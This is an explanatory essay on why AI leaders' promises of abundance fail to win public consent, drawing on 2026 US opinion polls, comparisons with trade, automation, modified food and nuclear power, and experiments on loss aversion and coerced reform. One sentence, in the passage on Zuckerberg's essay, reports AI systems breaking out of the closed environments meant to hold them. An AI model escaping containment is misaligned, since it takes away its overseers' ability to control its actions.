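# Why Promises of Abundance Fail to Win Public Consent for Disruptive Technologies

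## What is being promised, and what public consent means

A promise of abundance is the argument that people should accept a technology because it will make their society as a whole much richer, healthier or better supplied. Leaders of artificial intelligence companies now make this argument, as promoters of free trade, factory automation, genetically modified crops and nuclear power did before them. In each of those earlier cases, a large part of the public objected anyway. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have spent decades working out why. The reason matters because explaining the benefits better will do little to win people over unless they object because they haven't heard about those benefits.

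### The promises

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two and good governance people "can theoretically have anything else". He concedes that this will involve "whole classes of jobs going away", but expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can "seriously entertain new policy ideas", which he does not name. He sums up the bargain as "we'll all get better stuff".

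Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, makes a more specific promise. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that can run as millions of copies at once. Within five to ten years of such a system's arrival, he hopes for "the defeat of most diseases" and "the lifting of billions of people out of poverty". His dream scenario for poorer countries is growth of 20% a year, enough to raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head. He stresses that this will not happen by default, and he is less confident about growth and inequality than about inventions. He says little about how people will earn a living, which he attributes to "a lack of clear answers".

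Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's owner, Meta, published his own version of the promise in August 2026. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he writes that "the abundance of the future can be shared by everyone". He bases this on history, arguing that people feared every earlier advance would leave them behind, but each time more of them became prosperous. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) remarked that he was likening AI to earlier inventions just as AI systems were breaking out of the closed environments meant to hold them. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called robotics and AI "the path to abundance for all" (Fortune, 2026).

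Altman and Amodei describe a very large total gain that comes later and is spread over everybody. The losses come sooner and fall on identifiable people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a newer essay in which Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. A junior analyst can recognise herself in that forecast, but someone whose cancer AI will help cure in 2036 can't yet see themselves as a beneficiary because they don't know about the cancer. *AI has an awful image problem*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times, similarly argues that it is easier to identify the jobs AI upends today than to imagine the ones it will create.

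Not everyone in the industry expects AI to cause large job losses. Zuckerberg grants that adapting will be challenging, but he expects employment to grow over time because he thinks people will use AI more to invent things than to automate existing jobs. The large job losses are also only forecasts so far. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Amodei's warnings. So a worker who objects to AI to protect her job is often objecting to a loss she expects, and she may have heard it forecast by the same executives who promise AI's benefits.

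### Benefit, consent, acceptance, legitimacy

Aggregate benefit means a gain summed over a whole society, whoever receives it. If a technology gives $100 each to 900 people out of a thousand and costs the other hundred $500 each, the gains come to $90,000 and the losses to $50,000, so the aggregate benefit is $40,000. The winners could pay the losers back in full and still come out ahead, but the aggregate benefit is the same whether or not they do.

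Public consent is agreement by the people affected that a technology may go ahead. It can show in opinion, in votes, or in the absence of organised resistance. The absence of resistance is the weakest sign, since people also keep quiet when they see no way of being heard. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, used the industry's own term for consent when he warned at Davos that AI would lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy unless it improved health, education and the like (PC Gamer, 2026). His warning implies that people will agree to a technology if it delivers benefits they can see.

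Acceptance requires less than consent. A person accepts a technology by using it or putting up with it for any reason, including that her employer requires it or that the shop sells nothing else. Legitimacy is the belief that the right people made a decision in a fair way, so that even those who lose by it accept it. After an election, for example, most voters on the losing side obey a government they voted against because they think the count was fair.

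A person can use a technology and put up with it without thinking it legitimate. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026), first published in The New York Times, describes Robert Thomas, a 78-year-old retired psychologist who used to look forward to new devices. Now, he says, "my life is partly controlled by some electronic device", and he fantasises about punching a young tech worker. He also had ChatGPT write a speech for his wife's birthday, and the speech was beautiful. The article does not record his view on who should have made the decisions about AI, but his complaint is about control, which is at least close to a complaint about legitimacy. A count of users would include him but miss that complaint. The same caution applies to the Stanford University AI Index finding, reported by The Irish Times, that generative AI reached 53% of the population in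 the countries surveyed within three years, because that figure measures acceptance rather than legitimacy.

Some companies do talk about democratic choice. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas for sharing prosperity and invites others to choose among them "through the democratic process". The choice is about how to handle a move toward superintelligence that OpenAI treats as under way. Someone could like every policy offered and still think that nobody had asked her about the move itself.

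### Four explanations for a refusal

Suppose the same thousand people vote before any of them knows who will win. Each faces a 90% chance of gaining $100 and a 10% chance of losing $500, a bet worth $40 on average, and they vote it down.

Perhaps losing a dollar hurts people twice as much as gaining one pleases them (two is an illustrative figure; psychologists have ways of measuring the ratio). The bet is then worth 90 minus 100, and refusing it makes sense. Or perhaps people weigh gains and losses equally but see only an even chance that their $100 will arrive. The bet is then worth 45 minus 50, and they refuse again. The $500 may also misstate the loss, because the losers give up a trade or a place in the town, which no sum would replace. Or people may distrust the figures because the seller supplied them, or resent that somebody else placed the bet on their behalf.

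Each of these four explanations leads to the same "no", and all four can be true of the same person. Researchers therefore can't learn much about the cause from opposition alone, and have to look for situations in which the explanations lead to different results.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It should persist even when the gain is guaranteed. People who feel it strongly will turn down an even trade even when the gain is certain, goes to them personally, and comes in the same form as the loss. They will also react more to a warning than to equally large good news. If opposition fades as soon as the gain is secure, loss aversion explained little of it.

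Doubt about who will receive the gains should be easier to resolve. If this doubt drives opposition, news of national growth should do little to change people's minds, but a benefit their household has already received should change them. Support should also rise with the share that people expect for themselves. Evidence against this explanation would be a group of clear winners who believe that they will win and object just as much as everybody else. However, many people make sociotropic judgements, meaning that they judge a policy by its effect on their country or group instead of on themselves. A pensioner with no job to lose may oppose automation because of what it will do to her town. Her opposition does not show whether she expects to gain, but she may still doubt that the gains will reach her neighbours.

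One way to test whether money can replace what people lose is to offer more of it. If support stays flat as the offer rises, or drops because people take the payment as an insult, they have probably lost something that money can't replace. A likely candidate is social standing, the respect and rank that people believe they have in the eyes of others. If opposition disappears at some price, that would suggest money can replace the loss. Meta reports something that points toward this second result. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, where the company is building a large data centre, extra tax revenue funded a $50,000 bonus for teachers in 2026, and Zuckerberg writes that places where Meta invests for the long term are more supportive of development. But this is the company's own account, and the teachers are not obviously the people who lose by the project. An independent measurement of what the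 immediate neighbours think would be much stronger evidence.

Distrust is the easiest to isolate. A study can keep the proposal and its benefits fixed and change only who makes the proposal or who approves it. If support changes, the promiser or the process matters in its own right. Otherwise, people are reacting to the content. Amodei evidently expects support to change, since one reason he gives for having said little about the benefits of AI is that companies that talk about them "can come off like propagandists".

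In an interview quoted by The Star, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, instead complains that critics are winning "the battle of narratives" with end-of-the-world stories. In his view, the public has no deep objection but has heard too much bad news, and an honest account of the benefits should win it over. This view deserves to be taken seriously, partly because it is easy to test by giving people such an account and seeing how they respond.

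### How to read the evidence

An ordinary poll can show that people who distrust technology companies also tend to oppose AI, but not that the distrust causes the opposition, since something else, such as a recent layoff, might cause both. A survey experiment can test whether one thing causes another. For example, researchers might randomly assign 2,000 people to read either a paragraph about the benefits of AI or nothing. The two groups will otherwise differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the paragraph caused the difference.

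Suppose 40% of the people who didn't read the paragraph support AI, and 46% of those who did. The effect is 6 percentage points, the difference between the two shares. The same result is a 15% increase in relative terms, which sounds more impressive. With a thousand people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about 4 points, so a 6-point gap is probably real, but a 3-point gap might be due to chance.

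A conjoint experiment varies many features of a proposal at once. A participant might judge ten imaginary plans for bringing AI into a hospital, and for each plan a computer randomly chooses how many staff lose their jobs, how far waiting times fall, and whether the staff had a vote. The researchers then compare average support for plans with and without a staff vote. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can also compare their effects on one scale and estimate how large a cut in waiting times would offset a given number of lost jobs. The method suits the four explanations well because losses, personal gains, compensation and process can all appear in the same scenario, but its weakness is that the scenario is hypothetical.

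Where people answer on a scale, such as 1 to 7, studies often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average by 0.3 points, and most people's views stay roughly the same. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the text scores higher than about 58% of people who did not read it, compared with 50% if the text had no effect.

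People's stated opinions can also differ from their actions, since telling an interviewer that one opposes something commits a person to nothing. Amodei draws on this difference when he writes that anti-technology movements have historically been "more bark than bite", because people rail against a technology and then adopt it. But he limits the claim to matters of individual choice, and he notes that the technologies which opposition has really held back, such as nuclear power, tend to be collective political decisions. A purchase shows what one person wants, given that the product is on sale to everybody anyway, but not how she would vote on whether to allow it. AI involves both kinds of decision. A person can choose whether to open a chatbot, but she has much less say over whether her employer automates her department or whether a data centre goes up nearby. The Star reports that residents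 around the United States are fighting data centres over noise, disruption and secrecy. Shopping behaviour, votes and local protest are therefore evidence of different things.

### Why trade, automation, modified food and nuclear power

No public has yet lived with AI for thirty years. The four older cases offer that long a record, and each resembles part of the bargain that AI companies offer, though none fits completely. All four differ from AI in that AI executives warn of job losses and even extinction while they promise cures. Promoters of trade deals, for example, did not usually publicize how many people would lose their jobs.

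Trade is the clearest example of small gains spread across many people. Imports make goods a little cheaper for nearly every household, while a factory closure can ruin a town. Economists broadly agree that the gains exceed the losses, so an uncertain net benefit is a poor explanation for the resistance. But trade is an imperfect comparison for AI. The competitors in trade are foreign, so feelings about other nations affect people's opinions of it. A government can also put a tariff on steel more easily than it can keep out software. And trade mainly hurt factory workers, whereas Amodei's forecast concerns people starting office careers.

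Automation is the closest comparison, since it also involves machines taking over people's work. The column in The Irish Times argues that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were acting rationally in their economic interests, because ordinary workers waited decades for their share of the productivity gains. Even if Zuckerberg is right that humanity came out ahead every time, a weaver in 1812 could have been right to expect no benefit in his own lifetime. AI may differ in what displaced workers can do next. Earlier machines left plenty of tasks that only people could do. Amodei expects this to be true of AI for some time too, but he thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that such tasks are no longer plentiful.

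Genetically modified food is a useful case because shoppers decide for themselves whether to buy it, and researchers can compare what people say about it with what they buy. The early crops mainly helped farmers, by resisting insects or weedkillers, while the food looked and tasted much as before. That makes it a good test of whether people become more accepting of a technology once they share in its benefits. The case provides little evidence about lost jobs, however. People also can't avoid a labour market the way shoppers can avoid modified food that is labelled.

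With nuclear power, governments and utilities decided for everyone. A reactor concentrates the risk on its neighbours and sends the electricity elsewhere, and a small chance of disaster dominates the argument. The early promises were also extravagant, and Altman's phrase for future intelligence, "too cheap to meter", is an old nuclear slogan. But reactors did not threaten whole occupations, and a household cannot tell nuclear electricity from any other, while someone who uses a chatbot sees directly what she is getting. A public regulator also has to license a reactor before it runs, whereas AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model.

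## What opinion polls say about AI in 2026

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, and this holds across several ways of asking. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all based on probability samples, in which people are selected at random. It excludes the many online polls that anyone can join, which can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

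The five questions differ considerably. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports whether people are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the effect people expect AI to have on the United States over the next ten years, and its question also includes a middle answer.

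The other two polls offer no middle answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll on whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll for ABC and The Washington Post on whether AI is good or bad for society.

| Survey | Dates (2026) | Adults | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
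| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% | not offered | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every poll, but the margin depends on the wording. The ratio is almost six to one in Pew's survey, where 9% answered positively, and less than one and a half to one in the Ipsos poll, where 42% did. Choosing which figure to quote can therefore make AI look almost universally unpopular or the country look divided. Many people evidently hold mixed views and lean one way only when they have to. In Gallup's survey, the most common answer was that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

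Opinion has also worsened since 2021, when 37% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned. (The comparison is inexact because Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined it.) Most of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Since then, the share of all adults who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, although among adults under 30 it kept climbing, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share of Americans who were mainly excited went from 10% to 9% over those three years, even though AI systems improved greatly.

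### Growth and cures, but not jobs

Overall opinions of AI hide large differences in how people view its promised benefits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, some in February and March and the rest in June and July. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%), for a net score of +41. The economy scored −19, jobs −47 and personal privacy −63.

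Most Americans already believe that AI will help medical research, which is central to Amodei's promise. This counts against Huang's view that the public has simply heard too much bad news, because people can believe the good news about medicine and still expect AI to do more harm than good overall. Their optimism may not extend to their own treatment, though. When Quinnipiac University asked about health care instead of research, 45% of respondents expected more harm than good and 43% expected more good than harm.

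Americans are less confident that AI will bring economic growth. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a new index from Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, based on online answers from more than 7,300 adults in October. The statement that AI will lead to faster growth had a net score of +10, the only positive score among the index's six measures, while the statement that it will create more jobs scored −30.4. But YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist in May and June, found, like Annenberg, that more people expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it.

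These results may be compatible. A person who expects companies to produce more with fewer workers can agree that growth will speed up and still say the effect on "the economy" will be bad. But CivicScience and YouGov don't use probability samples, so the difference could also come from who answered.

People see the same mix of benefit and loss in AI companies' goals. In a May YouGov poll of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), 71% said the companies want to bring about scientific and medical advances, 78% said they want to replace human workers, and 78% said they want more power for themselves. At least about half the sample must therefore have said that the companies want both to advance science and medicine and to replace workers. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* again reported optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs.

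Berkowitz reads the gap between growth and jobs as a gap between what AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals. That reading goes too far, because the number of jobs is also a fact about the whole country. When pollsters do ask people about themselves, the answers are usually milder:

- In the October Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but the public split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally.
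- Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February about the next 20 years. For society, 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one. For themselves, it was 23% and 31%.
- In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

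The last figure also depends on the wording of the question. Annenberg asked about losing a job or having hours cut, which is broader than job loss alone, and about four in ten employed respondents were worried.

This pattern looks more like sociotropic judgement than fear for one's own pay. Millions of people who expect to keep their jobs still think AI will be bad for work in general. But doubt about who will receive the gains still matters, since only 23% in Gottfried and colleagues' survey expected a positive effect on their own lives. In the Ipsos poll, 54% saw a high risk that AI will increase economic inequality, with similar shares across income levels. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that people in a May YouGov poll expected high earners and technology companies to gain and low-paid workers to lose.

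### Wide use, little enthusiasm

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question, and that 24% use them daily. Users mostly find them helpful, with 30% of all adults saying that chatbots help their productivity and 5% saying they hurt it. Yet adults under 30 use AI more than older adults and are also more likely to expect it to harm society.

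In Annenberg's data, people who used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month split evenly on its effect on the country, 29% positive and 29% negative. People who never used it were negative by 54% to 9%. A poll can't show whether using AI wins people over or people who dislike AI avoid it.

On jobs, AI users and non-users barely differ. Among heavy users, 57% expected a negative effect, compared with 59% of light users and 58% of non-users. Even if using AI improves people's general opinion of it, these figures show no sign that it makes them less worried about employment. That limits how far companies can count on adoption to win consent.

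Opinion has moved fastest on data centres. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new ones in the respondent's own area rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July. Most of the same people answered both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the rise. Respondents' expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed in those months, which suggests that they were reacting to something about the data centres themselves. Heavy users of AI opposed them almost as often as non-users (60% against 64%).

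Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. All three are burdens on the neighbours, which fits the idea of concentrated losses. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so respondents could not say that they distrusted the company or that nobody had consulted them.

How strongly people feel is harder to tell. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good, so most of the intense opinions were hostile. Strong opposition to local data centres also grew from 31% to 44% between Annenberg's two surveys. Still, someone who answers "strongly oppose" may not attend a planning meeting or change her vote.

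Some of these opinions are also unsettled. Annenberg measured the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answers didn't help predict the second. For AI's effect on the country, the correlation was 0.64, so quite a few people must have changed their answers even though the overall result stayed almost the same.

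### Experts and other countries

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the American public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports Pew surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts from the second half of 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or presented at, one of 21 AI conferences. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

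Experts expect to gain more from AI than the public does. Of those surveyed, 76% thought it would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The survey can't separate the effect of expertise from that of personal gain, so it doesn't show that the public would agree with the experts if it knew as much as they do. Knowledge alone also doesn't obviously explain why experts disagree among themselves. At universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. Experts and the public are about equally likely to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, at 57% and 55%.

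Pessimism also varies from country to country. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, in which Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also among the more nervous and less excited countries. People in many other countries were more optimistic. Some of the difference may come from sampling, since people who answer online surveys in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

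The technology itself can't explain the remaining difference between these countries, because people in them use much the same chatbots. Ipsos points to Americans' widespread distrust of institutions and their belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Another possible explanation, consistent with Ipsos's own figures, is that Americans have noticed less benefit. In the United States, 49% of workers say that AI has saved them time at work, against an average of 62% across the 32 countries.

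### What people want from government

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast".

The same survey asked what the government should treat as important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers. Only about half gave high importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Most adults also rated growing the economy as highly important, so they do care about prosperity.

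They have little trust in the politicians and companies that might act on these priorities. According to Labow, 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Only 27% of Gallup's respondents trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a follow-up poll from September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These figures fit the distrust explanation, although the dislike of AI may have come before the distrust.

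AP-NORC attached no downside to any of its priorities, so a respondent could call every one of them extremely important. Quinnipiac came closer to offering a real choice in September, when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. Asked separately about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. But people who already think AI is moving too fast may see a delay as a benefit. Asking how many extra years they would wait for a cancer drug in return for the same standards would give them a harder choice.

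## Psychological experiments on losses and harm

Polls show that Americans expect AI to bring both cures and lost jobs, but not how large the benefit from cures would have to be to outweigh the job losses. Psychologists measure that kind of trade-off by offering people bets. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. Loss aversion is one of its main parts.

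### The reference point and the value function

Under prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, rather than by the total wealth it would leave them with. The reference point is usually what they have now, though it can be what they expected to have. A clerk whose salary is cut from $50,000 to $45,000 feels a loss of $5,000. If she had expected a raise to $55,000, staying at $50,000 may feel like a loss too.

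The value function turns each gain or loss into a felt value. In its simplest form, a gain of x dollars has the value x and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is how much weight people give losses relative to gains. If λ is 1, a gain and a loss of the same size cancel out. If λ is 2, a loss of $100 cancels out a gain of $200.

Suppose a reform gives everyone an 80% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $5,000. The expected gain is 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 5,000, or $600 a head, so a country of a million people would be $600 million richer. The felt value is different:

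0.8 × 2,000 − λ × 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,600 − 1,000λ

With λ at 2, the reform's felt value is minus $400, so if everyone weighs losses that way, everyone refuses. The felt value is zero at a λ of 1.6, and only people below that figure accept the reform.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated a median λ of 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The students typically wanted an even chance of winning $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, and $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. They received a flat fee whatever they chose, but Tversky and Kahneman report that paying people according to their choices makes little difference in experiments of this type.

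The 80/20 example leaves out two parts of the full theory. One is diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the second thousand dollars matters a little less than the first. The other is that people misweigh probabilities. With the median figures from the 1992 experiment, an 80% chance of a gain counts as if it were about 61%, and a 20% chance of a loss as if it were about 26%. Including both parts lowers the break-even λ from 1.6 to about 1.06. A person with those weights would reject the reform even if she were barely loss averse, because she discounts a likely gain and exaggerates an unlikely loss. Her refusal is therefore not enough to determine her λ, even in an example this simple.

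### How large loss aversion is

Researchers still often quote 2.25, but much more evidence is now available. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The average λ was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

A few very high estimates pull that average up. In the 2021 working paper by Brown, Imai and colleagues, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the median estimate was 1.69, and about 94% of the estimates were above 1. Studies of the general population found somewhat higher values than studies of university students, so the reliance on students probably doesn't explain the result. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than those from published ones, which might mean that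 journals prefer strong results, but the difference could also be due to chance.

In an earlier and much narrower analysis, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted the same model to 19 sets of raw data on bets that mixed gains with losses, and estimated loss aversion at only 1.31. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on the choice of studies and model.

Some critics doubt the principle of loss aversion itself. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened* describes how Gal came to doubt the principle as a graduate student. He had repeated a classic experiment in which people who own a mug ask more for it than others will pay. Psychologists had explained this difference by the pain of giving the mug up. Gal got the usual result but noticed that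 his participants barely cared about the mugs, and he began to suspect that they kept what they had out of inertia. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, thought that Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion but welcomed the broader message.

The dispute has since centred on small sums. Losing €6 won't leave anyone unable to pay the rent, so ordinary financial caution can't explain why a person refuses to risk €6 on a fair coin. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, studied 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. In one sample, 360 European car buyers considered coin flips that would win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. Someone who would risk €2 but not €3 had a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 6 divided by 3, or 2. Mrkva and colleagues found loss aversion even at these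 stakes. People who knew more about a subject were less loss averse about it, but experts were still loss averse.

The list of bets may have produced part of that result. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, pointed out that most of the losses on such lists are smaller than the gain, so careless answers look like loss aversion. In another of Mrkva and colleagues' tasks, the gain was $100 and the losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. Zeif and Yechiam calculated that a person answering at random would have an average λ of 3.47.

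They then ran the experiment both ways. With the original list, only 23% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When the losses ran from $4 to $8, evenly spread around the $6 gain and shown in random order, 51% accepted the same bet, and the average λ was 0.92. Loss aversion was weak at around $40 (λ = 1.16) and clearer at $100 (λ = 1.54).

*Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) defends the theory on technical grounds. In the theory's modern form, loss aversion is a kink in the value function at the reference point. Whether someone accepts a bet also depends on how they weigh probabilities and on diminishing sensitivity, so a person can accept an even bet and still be loss averse. The sceptics therefore haven't disproved loss aversion for small sums, but these other factors also make it harder to observe directly.

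For the 80/20 reform, the choice of estimate decides the outcome:

| Estimate | λ | Felt value of the reform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tversky and Kahneman, median student | 2.25 | −$650 |
| Brown and colleagues, pooled average | 1.955 | −$355 |
| Brown and colleagues, median estimate | 1.69 | −$90 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, stakes of about $100 | 1.54 | +$60 |
| Walasek and colleagues, pooled average | 1.31 | +$290 |

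The reform involves thousands of dollars, so the evidence on €6 bets matters less here than the evidence on larger sums. But at this scale, ordinary caution can also explain a refusal. A family without savings might lose its home if it lost $5,000, while gaining $2,000 would only make life more comfortable, so it could sensibly refuse even without loss aversion.

The size of the promised gain also matters. With λ at 2, the reform becomes acceptable if the gain rises from $2,000 to more than $2,500. The gains that Altman and Amodei describe are far more than 25% larger than the losses they expect. A λ of about 2 can explain why people reject a modest net benefit. If they reject an enormous one, either they don't believe they will receive it or something besides the weight of their own losses is holding them back.

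### From bets to policies

The reference point matters in politics because politicians can describe the same policy from different starting points. A rescue plan for a factory with 1,000 workers might be certain to save 900 jobs and lose the other 100. People who compare the plan with closing the factory see 900 jobs gained, while those who compare it with the factory today see 100 jobs lost.

Under prospect theory, people avoid risks when they see gains and take risks when they see losses. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested valued a 50% chance of winning $100 the same as a certain $36, so they would have taken a certain $40 over the gamble. But they valued a 50% chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $42, so they would have gambled rather than accept a certain loss of $45. By the same reasoning, people who see the rescue plan as a loss should be more willing to gamble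 on a riskier plan that might save every job.

Quattrone and Tversky (1988), in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, tested whether people treat gains and losses in politics as they do with money. Respondents choosing between political candidates or referendum options avoided risk when the choice concerned gains, sought it when the choice concerned losses, and were more sensitive to losses than to gains. Quattrone and Tversky connect this pattern with incumbents' advantage in normal times, when the challenger is the riskier choice.

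A promise of abundance usually offers a gain to people whose lives are already tolerable, and people in that position prefer the safe option. The promise should appeal more to voters who feel they are already losing and see a gamble as a way to recover. The theory therefore implies that people are less likely to consent to an upheaval when times are good.

### Voting against a reform one thinks beneficial

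These experiments still concern how people weigh outcomes. Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, asked whether people would vote against a reform even if they thought that its overall outcome was better. They gave 51 people at the University of Pennsylvania, almost all of them students, six proposals:

- a ban on television advertising by politicians
- compulsory vaccination against an epidemic flu
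- compulsory use of an unpleasant mouthwash by infected students, to stop a campus epidemic
- car insurance that pays out regardless of fault and removes the right to sue
- a ban on suing obstetricians
- a tax that doubles the price of petrol to slow global warming

More people considered each of the six reforms beneficial than would vote for it. The gap was largest for the mouthwash rule, which 88% considered beneficial and 66% supported. In 13.6% of all answers, people rejected a reform they considered beneficial, while in 2.7% they supported one they didn't consider beneficial.

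In a second experiment, Baron and Jurney emphasised the benefits more and asked opponents for their reasons. Of 60 participants, 45 refused to vote for at least one proposal that they considered beneficial. The clearest example was the vaccine, which would cut the share of people who caught flu from 20% to 10% but would itself cause the remaining cases. In a separate group that only judged the proposals, 96% said that vaccination would improve matters, but in the voting group only 42% supported it. The pattern was reversed for the petrol tax, which 24% of the judges thought beneficial and 39% of the voters supported.

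Some participants rejected these reforms because somebody would get hurt, but more objected for other reasons. Of the 30 who opposed the vaccine while accepting that it did more good than harm, 90% said that it would take away a choice that people ought to be able to make, and only 27% said that it would make some group worse off. The petrol tax was the exception. Of the 20 who opposed it despite thinking it beneficial, 85% said that it would spread the costs unfairly and 75% that it would leave some group worse off, but only 35% said that it would take away a choice.

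A third experiment asked 249 participants to explain their views in their own words, because a list of ready-made reasons might have influenced their answers. They mentioned rights more often than harm or fairness for every proposal except the petrol tax, where no one claimed a right to burn fuel. People again rejected reforms they considered beneficial, in 10.0% of cases, against 2.2% for the reverse.

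Baron and Jurney call these effects small but suspect that they underestimated them, because people who think a reform is unfair may therefore deny that it does more good than harm. Explaining the benefits better would not have won over these opponents, who had already accepted the benefits. Their complaint that a rule would take a choice away from people fits loss aversion, but it fits at least as well with the idea that the public cares who decides about AI.

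### Three different reasons to refuse

Loss aversion is easy to confuse with two other motives. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs because it is current. The rule against doing harm is a moral belief that one should not hurt some people to help others, even if the help outweighs the hurt. All three take the present as their baseline and can lead the same person to vote against the 80/20 reform.

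Researchers usually test for status quo bias by asking people whether they would repeal a reform already in force. In Baron and Jurney's second experiment, support was 58% when people voted on whether to pass the reforms and 67% when they voted on whether to keep them, after adjusting for how beneficial they thought the reforms were. In the third experiment, the figures were 63% and 67%. A bias of that size could decide a close referendum, but it is much smaller than the gap between negative and positive answers in most polls on AI.

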